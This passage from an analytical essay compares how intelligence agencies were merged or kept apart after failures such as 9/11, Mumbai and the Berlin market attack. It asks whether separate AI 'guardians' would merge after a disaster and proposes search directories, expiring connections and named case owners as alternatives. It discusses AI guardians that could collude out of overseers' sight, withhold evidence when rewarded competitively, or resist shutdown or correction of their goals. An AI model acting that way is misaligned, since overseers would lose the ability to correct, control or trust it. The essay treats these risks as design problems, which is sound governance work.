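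Turnbull described the arrangement as a federation of agencies. The police and ASIO kept their own heads and legal powers, and the attorney general still approved ASIO's warrants. This separation made the agencies easy to rearrange. In 2022 a new Labor government under Anthony Albanese returned the federal police to the attorney general, and in 2024 it did the same with ASIO. In May 2025, after winning another election, Albanese put both back under Home Affairs. Gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach seven months later, so that attack can't explain the change.

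### What decides the direction

| Case | Diagnosis | Structure before | Change | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, September 11, 2001 | Scattered information and nobody in charge | Separate agencies under a weak coordinator | Homeland Security department, DNI and counterterrorism center | All survive, but the DNI's office has shrunk |
| Israel, 1973 war | One agency's theory went unchallenged | Only Aman assessed intelligence for leaders | More analysis outside Aman | Aman remained dominant |
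| India, Mumbai attacks, 2008 | Poor coordination | National agencies and state police | New investigation agency; planned counterterrorism center | The agency survives; states blocked the center |
| Australia, 2017, no comparable failure | Changing threats needed closer coordination | Agencies under several ministers | Home Affairs department | Parts moved out in 2022 and 2024, and back in 2025 |
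| Israel, October 7, 2023 | Leaders dismissed warnings | Several agencies, with Aman dominant | Military reforms, but no merger | Bill for a state commission still before parliament |

The hypothesis that missed threats lead to integration fits the United States and the first weeks after Mumbai, but not Israel in 1973. Integration can also have other causes, as it did in Australia. A failure reopens the question of how agencies should be organized, but at least three things influence what happens next.

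One factor is the diagnosis, since people tend to move away from the arrangement they blame. Americans who blamed scattered agencies wanted one leader over them, while Israelis who blamed a dominant agency wanted it to have rivals. This pattern isn't reliable, though. The WMD Commission criticized conformity after the mistaken estimate on Iraq, but still wanted a more powerful DNI.

Existing plans also matter, partly because they can influence the diagnosis. Someone who has advocated a national director for years is likely to notice evidence that nobody was in charge. Yadin recommended more centers of analysis ten years before the Agranat Commission found that Israel needed them.

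Finally, a powerful opponent may be able to block the plan. The Pentagon weakened the DNI, Aman outlasted the Agranat reforms, and India's states stopped the counterterrorism center. Such opponents can defeat either a merger or a separation, so resistance usually favors the existing structure.

These three influences explain the cases in hindsight, but with only five cases and three flexible explanations, almost any outcome would have fitted. A better test would be to record the diagnosis, available plans and likely opponents soon after a failure, then predict what the government will do. Israel's next commission offers a chance to try this.

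### The failures that changed nothing

Historians and political scientists may also overestimate how often failure leads to reorganization, because scholars of reform have little to study when an attack leaves the agencies unchanged. A new department gives them hearings, archives and anniversaries to write about.

Suppose governments reorganize after 10 of 50 serious failures. If scholars write about nine of those 10 but only eight of the other 40, their readers will see 17 cases. The share followed by reorganization will appear to be:

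9 ÷ 17 ≈ 53 percent

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the true share is 20 percent. The bias is probably real, though, and it also affects this comparison, because each of its cases involves a reorganization or a serious proposal for one.

Many intelligence failures have not led to consolidation. Zegart's list includes the CIA's failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the Aldrich Ames spy case. Britain kept its police and three main intelligence agencies separate after bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005. The United States did not merge its agencies after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the embassy bombings of 1998 or the attack on the *Cole* in 2000. Someone who studied those three attacks in August 2001 might well have concluded that terrorism does not lead to consolidation.

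## Would a failure push divided AI guardians together in the same way?

After a failure by AI guardians, governments would face the same choice as after an intelligence failure: merge the guardians, divide them further or leave them alone. No published author appears to have argued that separate guardians would merge after a disaster as American agencies did after September 11. The argument is an inference from that history and from proposals made for other reasons.

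### One guardian or several

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a single guardian. His "AI Nanny" would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would use worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots to stop dangerous technologies while people worked out how to build much more powerful AI safely, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel thinks that technology is letting smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that governments are too slow to keep up. He dislikes the idea of a nanny but compares it to government, which he considers offensive but necessary.

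The "sysop" scenario is an older idea in which a superintelligence would enforce basic rules everywhere, much as a system operator decides what the users of a computer network can do.

Divided guardians, perhaps one each for pandemics, cyberattacks and rogue AI, would have only the data and powers their jobs required. The pandemic guardian could block an order for dangerous genetic material, for example, but could not shut down a power grid. If one malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands, the others would still work.

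The relevant limit here is on each guardian's authority, which is different from a limit on its intelligence. Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* would replace Goertzel's superintelligence with simpler and safer AI, but that AI would still help police the whole world. Turchin expects the secret service of a nuclear superpower to build it.

The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for separate systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services, each built for a task such as translation or engineering design. Developers can extensively test a stable product with a definite purpose before anyone uses it. Separate systems can also check each other, and Drexler argues that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. But he expects some services to coordinate others, and he thinks that accelerating progress could heavily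 concentrate AI capabilities.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the main opposing argument. He suggests that some future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy a city, or even civilization. If so, he thinks only extremely effective surveillance and policing, combined with strong global governance, could reliably prevent disaster. Bostrom does not say one AI system must do all this, and he leaves open whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny. Still, his argument favors a guardian with no gaps in its coverage, because a single missed attack could be catastrophic. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world so vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

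### From a failure to a single guardian

The argument that divided guardians would come together has five steps:

1. A threat falls between the guardians' areas of responsibility and causes a disaster.
2. Investigators discover that two or more guardians each had part of the warning.
3. The public blames the people in charge for missing the threat, and worries less about giving a guardian too much power.
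4. Joining the guardians is possible and looks like the remedy.
5. Once someone has joined the guardians, they are hard to separate.

If all five are true, guardians that start out separate will tend to merge into one, even if nobody planned it.

### A pathogen from a hacked laboratory

Suppose an attacker breaks into a biology laboratory's computers and uses its account to order genetic material for a dangerous pathogen. The cyber guardian detects the break-in but gives it a low priority among thousands of other cases, because the intruder steals no files and demands no ransom. The pandemic guardian checks the order and finds the material unusual, but lets it through because the laboratory has permission to buy it and a long record of legitimate research.

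Both decisions could be reasonable, as an invented example shows. Suppose laboratories place a million orders a year, and one is malicious. Hackers have recently broken into the laboratories behind 1,000 of the innocent orders, and about 1,000 innocent orders are as unusual as the malicious one. Either sign alone points to an attack only about once in 1,000 cases. If the two signs are unrelated among innocent orders, only about one innocent order a year will have both. The malicious order also has both, so an order with both signs has roughly an even chance of being an attack.

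After the disaster, investigators would find that one guardian had recorded the break-in and the other had recorded the order, the same pattern as in the Mihdhar case.

A merger would have brought the two halves of the warning together, but so would a single question. Before approving an unusual order, the pandemic guardian could have asked whether anyone had recently hacked the customer. The difficulty is that somebody had to think of this question in advance. The next attack might leave its traces with a different pair of guardians, and the number of pairs rises quickly. With n guardians, it is:

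n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Three guardians form 3 pairs, while ten form 45. Officials who have just missed a connection between one pair may prefer a merger because it seems to cover all the other pairs too.

### How well history supports each step

Before 2001, American agencies did miss threats that fell in the gaps between their responsibilities, as with the telephone calls that the NSA left to the FBI. AI guardians might face a worse problem, since an attacker who studied them could look for such gaps. But single agencies also overlooked some warnings they already held, such as the CIA cable that identified "Mukhtar", and a merged guardian could make the same kind of mistake.

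Investigators could probably show more easily that AI guardians had held separate pieces of a warning, because the guardians could keep complete logs of what each had detected. Investigators could even put all the information into one system, run it again and watch it raise the alarm. This demonstration would be very persuasive at a public hearing, but it would be misleading unless the investigators also included the thousands of harmless reports from the same period and counted the false alarms.

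They might also find that separation was not the main problem. The Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again* blames the failure to stop September 11 on agencies still built to fight a Cold War enemy. A pandemic guardian designed only for natural outbreaks might fail for a similar reason, and connecting it to a cyber guardian would not fix that.

It is less certain whom the public would blame. The idea that missed threats push agencies toward integration fits the United States better than Israel, which blamed its 1973 failure on the dominance of one agency. After a failure by AI guardians, many people might conclude that the government should not have relied on AI at all. And if a guardian itself caused the disaster, perhaps by wrongly disconnecting hospitals during a suspected cyberattack, people would have good reason to want its powers reduced.

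There is better evidence that integration would look like the remedy, because commentators already propose AI as a way to finish the reforms that followed September 11. Paul (2026), in *On 9/11’s 25th anniversary, modernizing government starts with remembering our past*, wrote that federal agencies still struggle to share information and that the reforms could guide them in building the data infrastructure AI needs. AFCEA's *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’* reports that Seth Jones, a security scholar, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the agencies were poorly prepared for threats from foreign states and were not sharing information about them.

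AFCEA, an association for military and intelligence technology, also describes a proposal by Lieutenant Colonel Mark Bailey to use AI as a layer that connects the agencies' data. He suggests that in 2000 such a system might have linked lead hijacker Mohamed Atta's repeated visits to the United States with his suspicious contacts abroad. This might have led officials to look at him more closely, though it would not have given them certainty. Bailey acknowledges that the system could raise false alarms and wants people to check its results.

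These writers want to connect human agencies and are not proposing a single AI guardian. But a system that connected the agencies' data would be an obvious tool for connecting their AI guardians too. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, now also coordinates the government's AI policy, so one official could promote both kinds of connection.

However, American integration usually stopped well short of a merger. History is therefore stronger evidence that a failure would lead to closer links between guardians than that it would produce a single guardian.

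Integration has not always lasted. The Department of Homeland Security has survived, but governments easily cut back Australia's Home Affairs department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

### Why it matters whether a merger can be undone

A simple model shows how much depends on the last step. Suppose that each of the first four steps has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that any one failure leads to a merger is then:

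0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent

The table shows the chance that a single guardian exists after several failures. In one version, mergers are permanent, and in the other, each has an even chance of being reversed before the next failure.

| Number of failures | Permanent mergers | Reversible mergers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 79% | 57% |
| 10 | more than 99% | 58% |

These percentages are invented, and real failures would not all create the same pressure. But if mergers are permanent, even moderate pressure after each failure will almost certainly produce a single guardian in the end. If governments can reverse mergers, the chance of a single guardian levels off. So it matters whether AI systems would be easier to merge than agencies, and harder to separate afterwards.

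### Would software be easier to join?

Joining government agencies is slow because they have different computer systems, rules and habits. AI guardians could be much more alike. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later response to Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, says that the report neglected foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many tasks. Readers of the report could easily imagine developers training a new model from scratch for every task. Drexler's own update to the report takes foundation models into account but still describes general intelligence as something that a flexible system of services can provide.

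If foundation models remain the usual way to build AI, the pandemic and cyber guardians might be copies of the same model with different data, tools and permissions. An administrator could then join them quickly by changing the permissions. The guardians would also share many blind spots, so keeping them apart would provide less backup than it seemed to.

Advanced AI systems might even start working as one without an official decision to merge them. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, suggests that they could cooperate far more easily than people do, for example by merging their goals. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) adds that copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, could run much larger parts of the economy than any company does today. Guardians that cooperate this easily could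 be officially separate but make joint decisions. If Drexler is right that collusion is easy to disrupt, designers could prevent this, but they would have to plan for it.

It is also unclear how well the systems could combine what they know. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that a company run by AI would spread ideas instantly and preserve every detail its copies had learned. In the comments on *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right*, one reader makes a similar claim about copies of the AI model Claude, but another doubts it. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so it would eventually run out of room for everything the other copies know. Training it on the new information instead may make it lose some of what it learned before. A merged guardian might therefore have access to information about both the break-in and the order without considering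 them together.

Some barriers are legal, and even perfect technology would not remove them. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA executive, told AFCEA that the intelligence agencies are not yet willing to pool all their raw information because they want to protect their sources. In most cases, the CIA also should not see some of the FBI's information about Americans. A government could join its guardians' software in a day and still spend years arguing about what data the combined system may use. After a disaster, though, it might settle that argument quickly by relaxing the rules.

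### Who would object?

The Pentagon and its allies in Congress weakened the 2004 intelligence reform. AI guardians would not have careers to protect or allies on congressional committees, so merging them might meet less resistance.

But people and organizations would own the guardians. A health department might run one and a defense ministry another, and each would have reasons to keep control. A company that supplied the pandemic guardian could lose a valuable contract if the government chose a competitor's model for the merged system. These owners could resist a merger much as the Pentagon did, especially if they controlled data that the merged guardian needed.

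Resistance would be even stronger between countries. Goertzel accepts that his AI nanny would require either one party to impose it on everyone else or the most powerful governments to cooperate much more closely than they do now. He expects cooperation to become easier once leaders see the dangers of new technology. Nuclear weapons are a discouraging precedent, because governments have recognized their danger for decades and still have not put them under common control.

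Allies may also want to keep their own systems. David Cattler, formerly NATO's senior intelligence official, told AFCEA that the alliance's 32 members make decisions by consensus. He asked how they would settle a dispute if each used a different AI model and the models reached fundamentally different conclusions from partly the same data. Cattler sees this as a problem, but the disagreement could also be a warning that one of the models is wrong. With a single shared model, the allies would agree more easily but might never notice the error.

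A failure is therefore more likely to produce one guardian within each country than one for the whole world.

### Cutting back a merged guardian

A powerful AI system might be able to protect itself, whereas the office of the Director of National Intelligence could not stop the president from cutting its staff. Goertzel considers the objection that the nanny might not let people correct a mistake they discovered in its goals. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His design would make the nanny open to suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, and strongly inclined against actions that a large majority of people would oppose. But he admits that it might misunderstand these safeguards too.

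Goertzel argues that the nanny would not become greedy or hungry for power, because those are human traits. Even without those traits, it could resist people, because one of its goals would be to prevent technologies that threatened its ability to carry out the others. A reliable way to switch it off might count as such a technology. The planned handover doesn't guarantee that the nanny's control would end. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny designed to prevent vastly more powerful AI forever.

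Even a guardian that never resisted could be hard to remove, because people would depend on it. A government with three separate guardians can switch one off for repairs and keep the other two running, but switching off a single guardian that does everything removes all the protection. Officials would be reluctant to do this, particularly after a disaster had convinced them they needed more protection.

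Governments can still withdraw powerful AI systems. AFCEA reports that the US government suspended Anthropic's Claude Mythos model over security concerns within days of its launch in June 2026. But that was a new commercial product that the country did not depend on for protection. Removing a guardian that had run a country's defenses for ten years would be much harder.

### Testing before a disaster

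AI guardians have a large advantage over agencies because engineers could test them repeatedly in simulation. Nobody could run the Mihdhar case a thousand times before September 11 to see where the information would get stuck. With the hacked laboratory, engineers could simulate many versions of the attack, find the ones that got past both guardians, and change what information the systems had to share. Drexler considers this kind of testing one of the main benefits of separate services. It could prevent some failures, and after others it would give officials a less drastic remedy than a merger.

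But tests only cover attacks that somebody thinks of. The FAA dismissed suicide hijacking as unlikely, and a team that made the same judgment about hacked laboratories would not test for them. Guardians built on language models could also misread a rule about sharing, as FBI agents misread the rules behind the wall, though engineers would have a better chance of catching the misreading before it mattered.

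The size of the disaster also matters. September 11 left Congress, the courts and the agencies able to investigate and reorganize. An engineered pandemic might kill so many people that no government could do either. The precedent therefore applies only to failures serious enough to force a change but that leave institutions working. A near miss might be enough to force a change, as the failed airliner bombing of 2009 was.

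People who accept Bostrom's argument would not want to wait even for a near miss. He points out that a thorough surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days. By that reasoning, a government should connect its guardians in advance, though it would then have to decide how closely to join them without a real failure to show where the gaps were.

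## What could let separate guardians warn each other without merging?

In the example of the hacked laboratory, one guardian recorded the break-in, another recorded the unusual order, and neither checked with the other. Governments have tried several ways to get agencies to consult each other without merging them. None has worked completely, but designers of AI guardians could borrow from them before a failure, while they still have time to think.

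### A catalog that everyone can search

Besides a new director and a counterterrorism center, the 9/11 Commission proposed a computer network in which every agency would keep its own files. It took the idea from a task force set up by the Markle Foundation, which promotes the use of technology for public purposes. The network would work roughly like this:

1. The officer who writes a report separates what it says from how the agency learned it, so that more people can read the first part.
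2. The report stays in the agency's own database. A shared directory lists the people, places and methods it mentions, and shows which agency has it.
3. An analyst elsewhere finds a match in the directory and asks for the details. Rules for that particular item decide whether the analyst gets them.
4. The network records the query, so that auditors can see who looked at what.

The Markle Foundation's *Creating a Trusted Network for Homeland Security* (2003) proposes further controls. An agency could limit access to one purpose and a fixed period. The logs would resist tampering, and opening them could require several parties to agree. The network would also search constantly for matches without waiting for a person to ask. In January 2000, nobody asked the NSA for Nawaf al Hazmi's surname, which such a search might have supplied.

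The task force rejected a central database because its contents would go out of date and lose their connection to the local people who understood them. It also rejected giving everyone access to all the information, because that would overwhelm analysts and increase the risk of leaks and abuse.

This design works well in the hacked laboratory example, where about 1,000 innocent orders a year are as unusual as the malicious one. If the pandemic guardian searched the directory after every unusual order, it would make about 1,001 searches a year and find about two matches, the attack and one innocent coincidence. A person could then call both laboratories. The cyber guardian would have to disclose the details of only two break-ins, whereas a merger would open all its files.

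A directory also helps if the clues to the next attack are split between a different pair of guardians. Ten guardians form 45 pairs, but they need only ten connections to a common directory. However, anyone who broke into the directory could learn whom the guardians were watching. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection can reduce this risk by letting two parties find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others.

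The guardians would still have to describe things the same way. If one listed break-ins by internet address and the other searched by customer name, the search would find no match.

### How much did the government build?

The 2004 intelligence reform required the president to create a network called the Information Sharing Environment. ASIS International's *A Plan for Sharing* (2006) reported that the Markle task force found trusted sharing was still "more of an aspiration than a reality". FCW's *Markle suggests ways info sharing, security can coexist* (2006) reported that the task force also wanted an effective way to settle disputes between agencies over how much to share.

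A 2009 directive required intelligence agencies to make everything they collected, and every analysis they produced, discoverable by automatic search. Baird Budinger and Smith (2011), in *Ten Years After 9/11*, compared this to a library catalog, which shows that a book exists without letting anyone read it. They reported that progress was slow and mostly limited to finished reports, not the data behind them. But they thought working habits had changed substantially, with analysts from different agencies forming temporary teams as problems arose. They were speaking for the Markle task force, so they had some interest in showing that its ideas worked.

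Baird Budinger and Smith believed that automatic matching could have helped stop the 2009 airliner attack by linking the father's warning to his son's visa and alerting the official who had granted it. But the State Department did search for a visa and missed it because of a misspelling, so automatic matching would have needed to allow for spelling mistakes. Baird Budinger and Smith also conceded that the government should have put controls in place before giving so many people access to the diplomatic cables that Chelsea Manning leaked.

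GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2023) gives the best account of what the government finished. A 2013 plan for the network had 16 objectives, and agencies had completed 13 of them by 2017. The other three were close to the heart of the Markle design:

- labeling data so that computers could find it across different networks
- checking users' identities and controlling what each could see
- setting automatic rules for finding and opening records

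Agencies later ran projects related to all three, but nobody assessed how much work remained. The program's manager had resigned in 2017 and had not been replaced. In 2020 Congress barred the president from delegating the program to the Director of National Intelligence, but left the director responsible for appointing its manager. According to the follow-up page for GAO's *Counterterrorism*, the White House did not respond to a recommendation to fill the post, and Congress had not clarified the law by August 2023.

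Technology was probably not the main obstacle. The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that the necessary technology already existed and that the legal and policy questions were harder. Designers of AI guardians could build common labels and access rules into new systems, which is easier than adding them to old databases. But they would still need someone with the authority and incentive to complete the work.

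### Germany's line between watching and arresting

German law still follows the Allies' 1949 rule that police and intelligence services must be separate. The domestic intelligence service may secretly watch people before there is a definite sign of a crime, but it cannot arrest them. The police can make arrests, but they generally need a specific suspicion or danger before they use intrusive powers. German lawyers have a saying to the effect that no one should both know everything and be allowed to do everything.

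After September 11, Germany looked for ways to pass warnings between its police and intelligence agencies. Three of the hijacker pilots had lived in Hamburg. In December 2004, the government opened a joint counterterrorism center in Berlin, where about 40 federal and state agencies discuss threats and particular suspects. Police and intelligence officers work in separate units and meet regularly. The center has no director who can give the agencies orders, and each agency may share only what the laws governing it allow.

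In 2006 Parliament approved a shared anti-terror database. Police and intelligence officers could both see basic details about a suspect, such as a name and address. More sensitive details, such as bank accounts and religion, normally stayed hidden. An officer whose search matched a suspect could see which agency had the file. The officer then had to ask that agency for the hidden details. In an emergency, such as an immediate threat to someone's life, the officer could open them at once.

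The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the database in April 2013. It accepted the basic design, largely because the database mainly helped agencies find out who had relevant information. But intelligence services can collect information with few preconditions, so police who received it freely could escape the limits on their own powers. The court therefore held that police and intelligence services must generally keep their data apart. They may exchange data for police operations only to serve an exceptionally important public interest, and only under a law that sets a clear and demanding threshold.

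In later rulings, the court asked whether the receiving agency could lawfully have collected the same information for its own purpose by equally intrusive means. Suppose an intelligence service taps a telephone and hears about a planned bombing and the sale of a few cartons of untaxed cigarettes. The police could lawfully tap a telephone to prevent the bombing but not to investigate the cigarette sale, so the service may tell them only about the bombing.

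Several parts of the 2006 law failed the court's review. For example, it allowed agencies to store data about people who had innocent contact with a suspect. It also let officers search by a hidden detail, such as religion, and immediately see the names of those who matched. The court required audits at least every two years and regular reports to Parliament and the public. Parliament revised the law in 2014.

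Designers could apply the same test to AI guardians. The pandemic guardian could learn that hackers had entered a laboratory's ordering system, because it needs that information to judge the laboratory's orders. It would not be allowed to read the staff's private e-mails just because the cyber guardian had copied them while investigating.

The joint center could not prevent every failure. During 2016 its members repeatedly discussed Anis Amri, a Tunisian whose asylum claim Germany had rejected, and judged an attack by him unlikely. That December he drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market, killing 12 people. The legal barrier had not stopped the agencies from discussing him, but he moved between states and no agency took lasting charge of his case. The interior minister then proposed replacing the states' intelligence offices with a stronger federal service. The states rejected the plan,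 which would still have kept intelligence separate from the police.

### Paying people to share

A good directory and a clear law may achieve little if people gain nothing by sharing. In *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013) tested how much rewards matter. In their experiment, 100 people worked in anonymous pairs to complete a database of four entries. Each entry described a combination of two traits, such as nationality and language, and showed whether people with that combination were "targets".

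In the basic version, two players each received a different two of the database's four entries. Each then decided how many entries to send the other, at a cost of $1 per entry, and could send false ones. Finally, each tried to fill in the whole database. Under cooperative rewards, both players won $12 if either got everything right. Under competitive rewards, the first to get everything right won $24 and the other won nothing.

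Each pair played 16 rounds under one set of rewards before the players changed partners. Another version gave each player four entries drawn at random, with possible repeats.

| Entries each player received | Average sent under cooperative rewards | Average sent under competitive rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with no overlap | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| Four, with possible repeats | 1.72 | 1.14 |

Competitive players still shared a good deal, although game theory predicts that people who care only about their own winnings will share nothing. But they also sent false entries more often than cooperative players did. About half of the answers were right under competitive rewards, and cooperative rewards raised this by 15 to 20 percentage points.

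Cooperative rewards seem to have worked mainly by making people share less with partners who behaved badly. In the basic version, players under cooperative rewards sent about 0.4 fewer entries in the round after their partner sent false information. Players under competitive rewards sent about as many entries as before but were more likely to send false ones in return.

Players with more information did not share significantly more, and under competitive rewards they shared less. Berg and colleagues see this as a warning to agencies that collect ever more data. There may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Four random draws from four entries contain, on average, this many different ones:

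4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7

These players therefore had fewer gaps to fill than players with two entries, and they often had the same entries as their partners. The game also left out secrecy, careers and the fear of prosecution, so it shows that rewards can affect sharing, but not how strongly they do so in a real agency.

Developers of AI guardians could easily recreate the competitive version by accident. If they train or select each guardian by how many threats it stops alone, it may learn to withhold useful evidence. Companies that supply guardians would have a similar incentive if the government renewed their contracts on that basis. A shared reward for stopping threats would help, but developers would not want guardians to retaliate by withholding warnings, as the players did. Shared rewards might also make guardians agree with each other too readily. One solution would be to reward guardians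 jointly for passing on useful evidence but score each one's conclusions separately.

### Rules to agree before a failure

Some rules are easier to agree on before anyone knows which agency or company they will embarrass. The most useful might be that every case involving more than one guardian must have a named owner. When a search matched information held by two guardians, the system would open a case and assign it to a person, who would remain responsible until someone else accepted it. The owner could ask any guardian for help and report a refusal to a superior, but could not take control of the guardian. This would address what went wrong with Mihdhar, Abdulmutallab and Amri, as long as owners had few enough cases to give each one attention.

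Governments could also set expiry dates for emergency powers. The USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed within seven weeks of September 11, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, including one that loosened the "primary purpose" rule behind the wall. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

One of the other two later became the legal basis for the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Congress renewed it several times before Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. The approaching June 2015 deadline then gave critics leverage, and Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date may therefore do little unless the public learns how officials have used the power.

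In the earlier model of repeated failures, the chance that a single guardian existed leveled off at about 58 percent when each merger had an even chance of being reversed before the next failure. If only two mergers in 16 were reversed, it would level off at about 85 percent. Engineers could make temporary connections between AI guardians shut off automatically on a set date unless officials published the connection's record and voted to renew it.

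A third rule could require any inquiry to consider repairs before it recommends a merger. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is a partial model. Its recommendations often concern a particular part, procedure or training course. The board is independent of the department that regulates aviation and can recommend changes but not order them, though the secretary of transportation must respond within 90 days.

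After a failure by AI guardians, investigators could rerun the events with one new channel between the guardians, and then with a merged guardian. If the channel worked about as well as the merger, they would have to recommend the channel first. This test could be biased toward the channel, because investigators would already know which connection had been missing. They should also test both arrangements on simulated attacks that the channel's designers had not seen.

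A legislature can repeal any of these rules after a disaster. But if repeal required a public vote and an explanation, officials could not merge the guardians just by changing a setting.

### Can a narrow channel carry enough?

Barriers to sharing information can lead to deaths. In 2001 confusion over the wall kept experienced FBI agents out of the search for Mihdhar. In Germany in 1998, an informant told Brandenburg's state intelligence office that three neo-Nazi fugitives were looking for weapons. The office wanted to protect the informant, so it would not let the police use the report. The three, who called themselves the National Socialist Underground, murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007.

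In both cases, though, a short message could have helped without a merger. The German police needed to know what the fugitives were planning, but did not need control of the intelligence office or its other files. The office might have been able to pass on the report's content without revealing its source. But if only a few people knew of the plan, the content alone could have exposed the informant. Someone would then have had to weigh the informant's safety against the danger from the fugitives, and a merged agency would have faced the same choice.

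The arrest of Faisal Shahzad shows how a narrow channel can work. On May 1, 2010, he tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square. Two days later, at 11:40 a.m., the FBI asked for his name to be added to the No Fly list. According to Baird Budinger and Smith, all airlines had received notice within about an hour and a half. Shahzad still boarded a flight to Dubai that evening, because the airline had last checked its passengers against a list from that morning. Border officers caught the miss when they found his name on the final passenger list, and agents removed him from the plane. The FBI did not have to run the airline or the border agency for its warning to reach them.

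A list works well for a suspect whom someone has already identified, but it is much less useful when each guardian has only a faint clue, too weak to prompt a search of the list. Only a system that examined all their records together might notice the pattern, which is the best argument for pooling the data. But that system would not need the power to act on what it found. Following the German principle, a government could let one system read widely and send warnings while the separate guardians kept the power to block orders or disconnect networks.

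Engineers would have to ensure that guardians did not treat those warnings as commands. If the power grid's guardian automatically disconnected a region whenever it received an alarm, a hacker who controlled the system sending the alarms could cause a blackout. The grid's guardian should therefore look for its own evidence before taking drastic action. Different organizations should also control the two systems' permissions, so that no single administrator could merge them.
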